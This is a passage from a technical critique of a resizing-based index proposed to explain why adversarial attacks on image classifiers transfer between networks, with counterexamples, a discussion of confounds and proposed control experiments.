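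For the other five attacks, Peng and colleagues compared finished attacks and found that those with a higher index transferred better. An effect at other sizes is necessary for transfer, in the ordinary sense, only if attacks without that effect fail to transfer. To show this, someone would have to block the effect at other sizes while keeping it at the original size, and find that the attack no longer transferred. Comparing finished attacks can't show this because it doesn't separate the two effects.

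A strong attack may push the old labels far down at every image size and also fool more victim models, without either effect causing the other. The success rates of the five attacks were 2.1%, 4.4%, 19.8%, 58.4% and 60.0%, so the trend mostly reflects the difference between two weak attacks and two strong ones.

Strength here means an attack's effect on a classifier, because the perturbations were all about the same size. Liu and colleagues measured size as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, which was between 23.3 and 23.8 for all five attacks.

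In the comparison of loss functions by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, described earlier, changing only the loss made the attack stronger, without any resizing during the attack. The true label fell further down the ranking on the surrogate, on the victim, and on attacked images with altered brightness, contrast or noise.

### A counterexample

A hypothetical classifier responds only to the average colour of an image. An attacker adds the same slight green tint to every pixel, which raises the scores of 300 labels, including the target label, above those of the image's top 50. The original top 50 keep their order and move to places 301 to 350, an average rank of 325.5. Resizing doesn't change a uniform tint, so the ranks are the same at every size and the index is 2 × 325.5 = 651. The attack also transfers to any other classifier that responds to colour in the same way.

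Suppose a perturbation with a fine texture affects a different classifier only when the image is enlarged. The old labels then fall to places 601 to 650 on enlarged images but keep their places on shrunken ones.

| Attack | Average rank, enlarged | Average rank, shrunken | Index I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform tint | 325.5 | 325.5 | 651 |
| Texture that works only when enlarged | 625.5 | 25.5 | 651 |

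The tint uses no feature with a particular size, and the texture depends entirely on size, yet the index is the same.

Real classifiers respond to much more than average colour, and a tint within the usual budget would rarely fool them. But the same arithmetic applies to any pattern that a surrogate recognizes equally well at all the tested sizes. A high index is therefore equally consistent with the tolerance explanation described earlier and with Peng and colleagues' explanation.

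### What the average hides

The index averages over labels, images and sizes, so very different attacks can produce the same number. For example, each of these three would give an index of 241:

- On every image, five of the 50 labels fall to the last five places and the other 45 take places 1 to 45.
- On every image, all 50 labels fall by 95 places.
- On one image in ten, all 50 labels fall to the last 50 places, and on the other nine nothing changes.

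An attack of the first kind may have affected one object in each picture, while an attack of the third kind fails on most pictures. Either the median rank or the share of labels that leave the top 50 would distinguish the two.

The choice of labels causes a further problem. The self-universal hypothesis is about content that the surrogate overlooks at the original size and notices at another. But the top 50 labels on an image enlarged by 20% may be largely the same as those on the original, and Peng and colleagues don't report how much the lists overlap. Suppose 45 labels are on both lists and an attack moves them to an average rank of 400. If it also moves the five new labels to an average of 400, the overall average is 400. If it leaves the new labels near the top, at an average rank of 10, the overall average is

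$$\frac{45\times 400+5\times 10}{50}=361.$$

An attack that ignores all the newly noticed content would therefore score only about 10% lower than one that fully exploits it.

Many of the 50 labels may also not correspond to separate objects in the picture. In the poodle photograph that Brama and colleagues used, two poodle labels shared 99% of the confidence, leaving about 1% for the other 998. The index would give 48 of those labels the same weight as the two poodle labels. More than 100 of ImageNet's labels are dog breeds, so many of the 48 would probably be other dogs. They would fall together in the ranking if the attack made the animal look less like a dog, even if it did not change the background.

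### Two curves and a doubtful grouping

The gap between Peng and colleagues' two curves shows that attacks with the same index can have different success rates. If attacks transferred only by using content at different sizes, and the index measured how much they used it, those rates should be similar. Something the index doesn't measure must therefore affect transfer as well.

At least one of the five other attacks may be related to resizing. It warps the image elastically, which stretches some parts and squeezes others. If warping moves two points from 50 pixels apart to 55, it enlarges the patch between them by 10% in that direction. Only this attack and the one that shuffles and rotates blocks had high success rates. Without the warping attack, the upper end of the curve depends on the block attack alone.

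It is hard to vary an image's geometry without resizing some of it. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) compared several geometric changes in untargeted attacks from ResNet-50 on ConViT, a vision transformer. An affine change combines shifting, rotation, resizing and slanting, and a perspective change can also tilt the picture. A thin-plate spline bends the image smoothly, like a metal sheet held at a few points.

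| Change during the attack | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 13.7 |
| Elastic warping | 23.0 |
| Thin-plate spline | 37.5 |
| Affine | 41.3 |
| Perspective | 49.3 |

Every change improved transfer, and those that kept straight lines straight did best. Liang and colleagues conjecture that preserving the picture's structure keeps the gradient's direction stable, while free warping disturbs it. This explanation doesn't refer to features of particular sizes, but affine and perspective changes both include resizing, so the results don't rule out a special role for size. The results also come from one surrogate and one victim.

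### Self-transferability

The index doesn't appear in Liu and colleagues' paper or its supplement, and they give no reason for leaving it out. They still include the picture of the vase and write that warping, frequency noise and block-wise changes "uniformly impact multi-scale feature exploitation". But they base this remark on self-transferability, which can be used to compare resizing with other changes.

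They scored the 12 attacks mentioned earlier, in 40 settings. They changed the attacked image and its clean original in the same way, then subtracted the surrogate's confidence in the target label on the clean image from its confidence on the attacked one. If both images are rotated and the confidence in "street sign" is 0.70 on the attacked image and 0.01 on the clean one, the score is 0.69.

Seven of the changes were geometric: resizing, rotation, shear, perspective, flipping, cropping and shifting. The other five altered hue, brightness, contrast or saturation, or inverted the brightest pixels. Liu and colleagues applied each change at 100 strengths and averaged the scores. The strongest resizing enlarged or shrank the image by a factor of 2.5, and the strongest rotation turned it 180 degrees. The researchers calculated how closely each of the 12 scores followed the attacks' transfer to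 14 victims.

The scores for most geometric changes correlated strongly with transfer. An attack that still produced its target label on the surrogate after resizing was likely to produce it on other networks too, which supports the useful part of Peng and colleagues' idea. But the same was true of rotation, shear and shifting, and rotating or shifting an image leaves every object at its original size. If the resizing result were evidence that attacks transfer through features tied to size, the rotation and shifting results would equally be evidence for features tied to angle and position. It is simpler to suppose that all these tests measure how well an attack survives when the perturbation no longer lines up with the network's grid.

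Scores on the colour tests tracked transfer poorly across methods. If a stronger attack did better at everything, those scores should have tracked transfer too, so this is evidence against the simplest version of the argument from strength. Geometric changes therefore seem to measure something that colour changes don't, although it isn't specific to size.

The design of the attacks may explain part of the difference. The colour scores did follow transfer closely within two of the methods, and Liu and colleagues note that both methods alter the image's colours during the attack. An attack that uses colour changes should withstand them, whether or not it transfers well. The same applies to resizing, so a fair test of the index should also include attacks that never resize any part of the image.

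The 40 settings come from only 12 attack methods, so they aren't independent. Four methods account for 32 settings: ten each for Diverse Inputs and elastic warping, seven for frequency noise, and five for an attack that changes blocks of the image. The other eight methods have one setting each. A correlation over all 40 settings therefore gives most of the weight to four methods. Liu and colleagues checked the links between the 12 tests with a second correlation measure, based only on rank order, and found the same groups, but this check doesn't correct the imbalance between methods.

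Their work on face recognition shows how much the choice of test can matter. When they tuned the full S4ST attack by its average score over all 12 tests, the average had a correlation of only 0.37 with actual transfer. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they tuned the base operation alone, and to 0.97 when they also replaced the average with the resizing test. This is weaker support for size than it looks, because all the settings belonged to one attack, which varies only the size and position of the picture, so a resizing test should suit it particularly well. The perspective test also gave good results for tuning.

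### Agreement within a method and across methods

Liu and colleagues also examined three older indicators that researchers have used to explain or predict transfer. The first is the diversity of the transformed images, which they measured by the surrogate's average loss on 50,000 transformed clean images. The second is how far a transformation moves the surrogate's attention, meaning the image regions that contribute most to the target label. The third is the average size of the gradient during the attack.

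Each of these followed transfer when Liu and colleagues varied the settings of a single method, but only weakly when they compared different methods. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two attacks, P and Q, have these success rates at three values of an indicator:

| Indicator | Success rate of P (%) | Success rate of Q (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 15 | 55 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 |

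The correlation between the indicator and the success rate is 1 within each attack but only 0.2 across all six results. The indicator would help someone tune P, but it wouldn't show that Q is much better.

The index I has a milder form of this problem. It tracks transfer within each of Peng and colleagues' two groups of attacks, but the relationship differs between the groups. In Liu and colleagues' study, the resizing and rotation scores tracked transfer much more consistently across methods than the three older indicators did, but the comparison didn't include I. It is therefore unclear whether self-transferability does better because it follows the target label instead of the old labels, because it uses confidences instead of ranks, or because the set of attacks was different.

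### The case for Peng and colleagues' reading

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test every transformation. Testing more would make the correlation more reliable, but it wouldn't answer the main objection, because the finished attacks could still differ in overall strength.

A better defence of the index is that it led to a prediction that could easily have failed. An attacker can satisfy a targeted loss by moving the target label to the top, which by itself raises the index from 51 to 53 at most. There is also no direct reason for attacks that vary intensity or blend in other pictures to work on an image twice the size. Yet among attacks that don't deliberately resize the image, those that transferred better also pushed the old labels further down on resized images. If size were irrelevant to transfer, this pattern would need another explanation.

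Peng and colleagues could also reply that an attack's strength is compatible with their explanation. An attack may be strong because it changes the surrogate's response to several objects in the picture, and resizing is one way to make the surrogate respond to them. Rotation and cropping could have a similar effect by changing which objects dominate. If so, the correlation with rotation supports a broader version of the self-universal hypothesis, in which any transformation can help if it brings out content that the surrogate otherwise gives little weight.

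That version is plausible, but it no longer gives size a special role. The index also doesn't test it directly, because the top 50 labels mix overlooked content with the main object.

### Tests that could separate size from strength

Neither paper reports the tests below. The simplest of them could reuse existing attacked images.

The index leaves out the original size, so the first control is to measure the average rank there too and subtract it:

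$$\Delta(s)=A(s)-A(1).$$

If the tint in the earlier example gives an average rank of 325.5 at every size, its Δ(s) is always zero. If the texture attack also gives 325.5 at the original size, its Δ(s) is +300 on enlarged images and −300 on shrunken ones. These values cancel in an average, so researchers should plot Δ(s) at each size. They could then compare attacks with similar ranks at the original size and check whether those with a stronger effect at other sizes still transfer better. If they don't, overall strength probably explains the relationship between size effects and transfer.

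Another version of the index would count only labels that enter the top k because of the resizing:

$$N_s(x)=\mathrm{Top}_k(R_s(x))\setminus \mathrm{Top}_k(x).$$

This comes closer to measuring overlooked content. A label that moves from 51st place to 49th isn't good evidence of a newly detected object, so the test should require a larger jump, such as from below 100th place into the top 20. It should also compare the new labels with old ones that have similar ranks on the resized clean image, because a label in 20th place has less room to fall than one in first.

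Researchers could also calculate the same index with rotation or random noise instead of resizing. For a rotation, they would take the top 50 labels for the rotated clean image and find their ranks for the rotated attacked image. A quarter turn is especially useful because it moves every pixel without blending any and leaves all sizes unchanged. For noise, they would add the same random values to both images. Each change should disrupt clean images about as much as the resizing does, since comparing a mild rotation with a twofold enlargement would be unfair. If the rotation index predicts transfer as well as the resizing index does, the results give no reason to single out size.

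The attacks also need to be matched in strength. Equal budgets don't ensure this, because the five attacks had nearly equal perturbations but very unequal success rates. One could instead stop each attack once the old labels reach the same average rank at the original size, say 300, and then measure the index and the transfer. Stopping at different steps could introduce other differences, so the experiment should be repeated with several stopping points. One could also test whether, within a single attack, the images with a higher index are the ones that fool the victim models. This keeps the method and its settings constant, although some images are easier to attack than others.

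All these controls improve the correlation, but a test of necessity has to change the perturbation itself. The attacker could look for a perturbation that produces the target label at the original size and leaves the surrogate's output unchanged at other sizes:

$$\min_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),y_t\big)+\lambda\sum_{s\neq 1} d\big(f(R_s(x+\delta)),\,f(R_s(x))\big).$$

Here y_t is the target label, d measures the difference between two sets of confidences, and λ sets the importance of keeping the confidences at other sizes unchanged. Tan and colleagues made perturbations with a separate label for each size, which suggests that such an attack is feasible. If these attacks transferred as well as ordinary ones of equal strength, then an attack would not need to affect the surrogate at other sizes in order to transfer.

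A failure to transfer would be harder to interpret, because the extra condition might make the attack rely on quirks of the surrogate. This happened when Nakkiran's attack had to leave ten other networks unaffected. The experiment therefore needs a matching attack that leaves the surrogate's output unchanged on rotated images instead of resized ones. If the rotation condition reduces transfer just as much, the attack depends on general resistance to geometric changes. If the size condition reduces transfer clearly more, that would be much better evidence that size matters than the index can provide.

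Changing how networks are trained would also test this question. Liu and colleagues' experiment with random resized crops partly tests it, but crops also change position and content. They found that the geometric tests still correlated with one another on a surrogate trained without random crops, so the crops can't be the only source of that pattern. A more specific experiment would be to train some networks on objects of one fixed size and others on objects of many sizes, with the same object positions and similar accuracy. If features tied to size explain transfer, resizing during the attack should improve transfer much less between the single-size networks than between the others, while rotation should help about equally in both groups.
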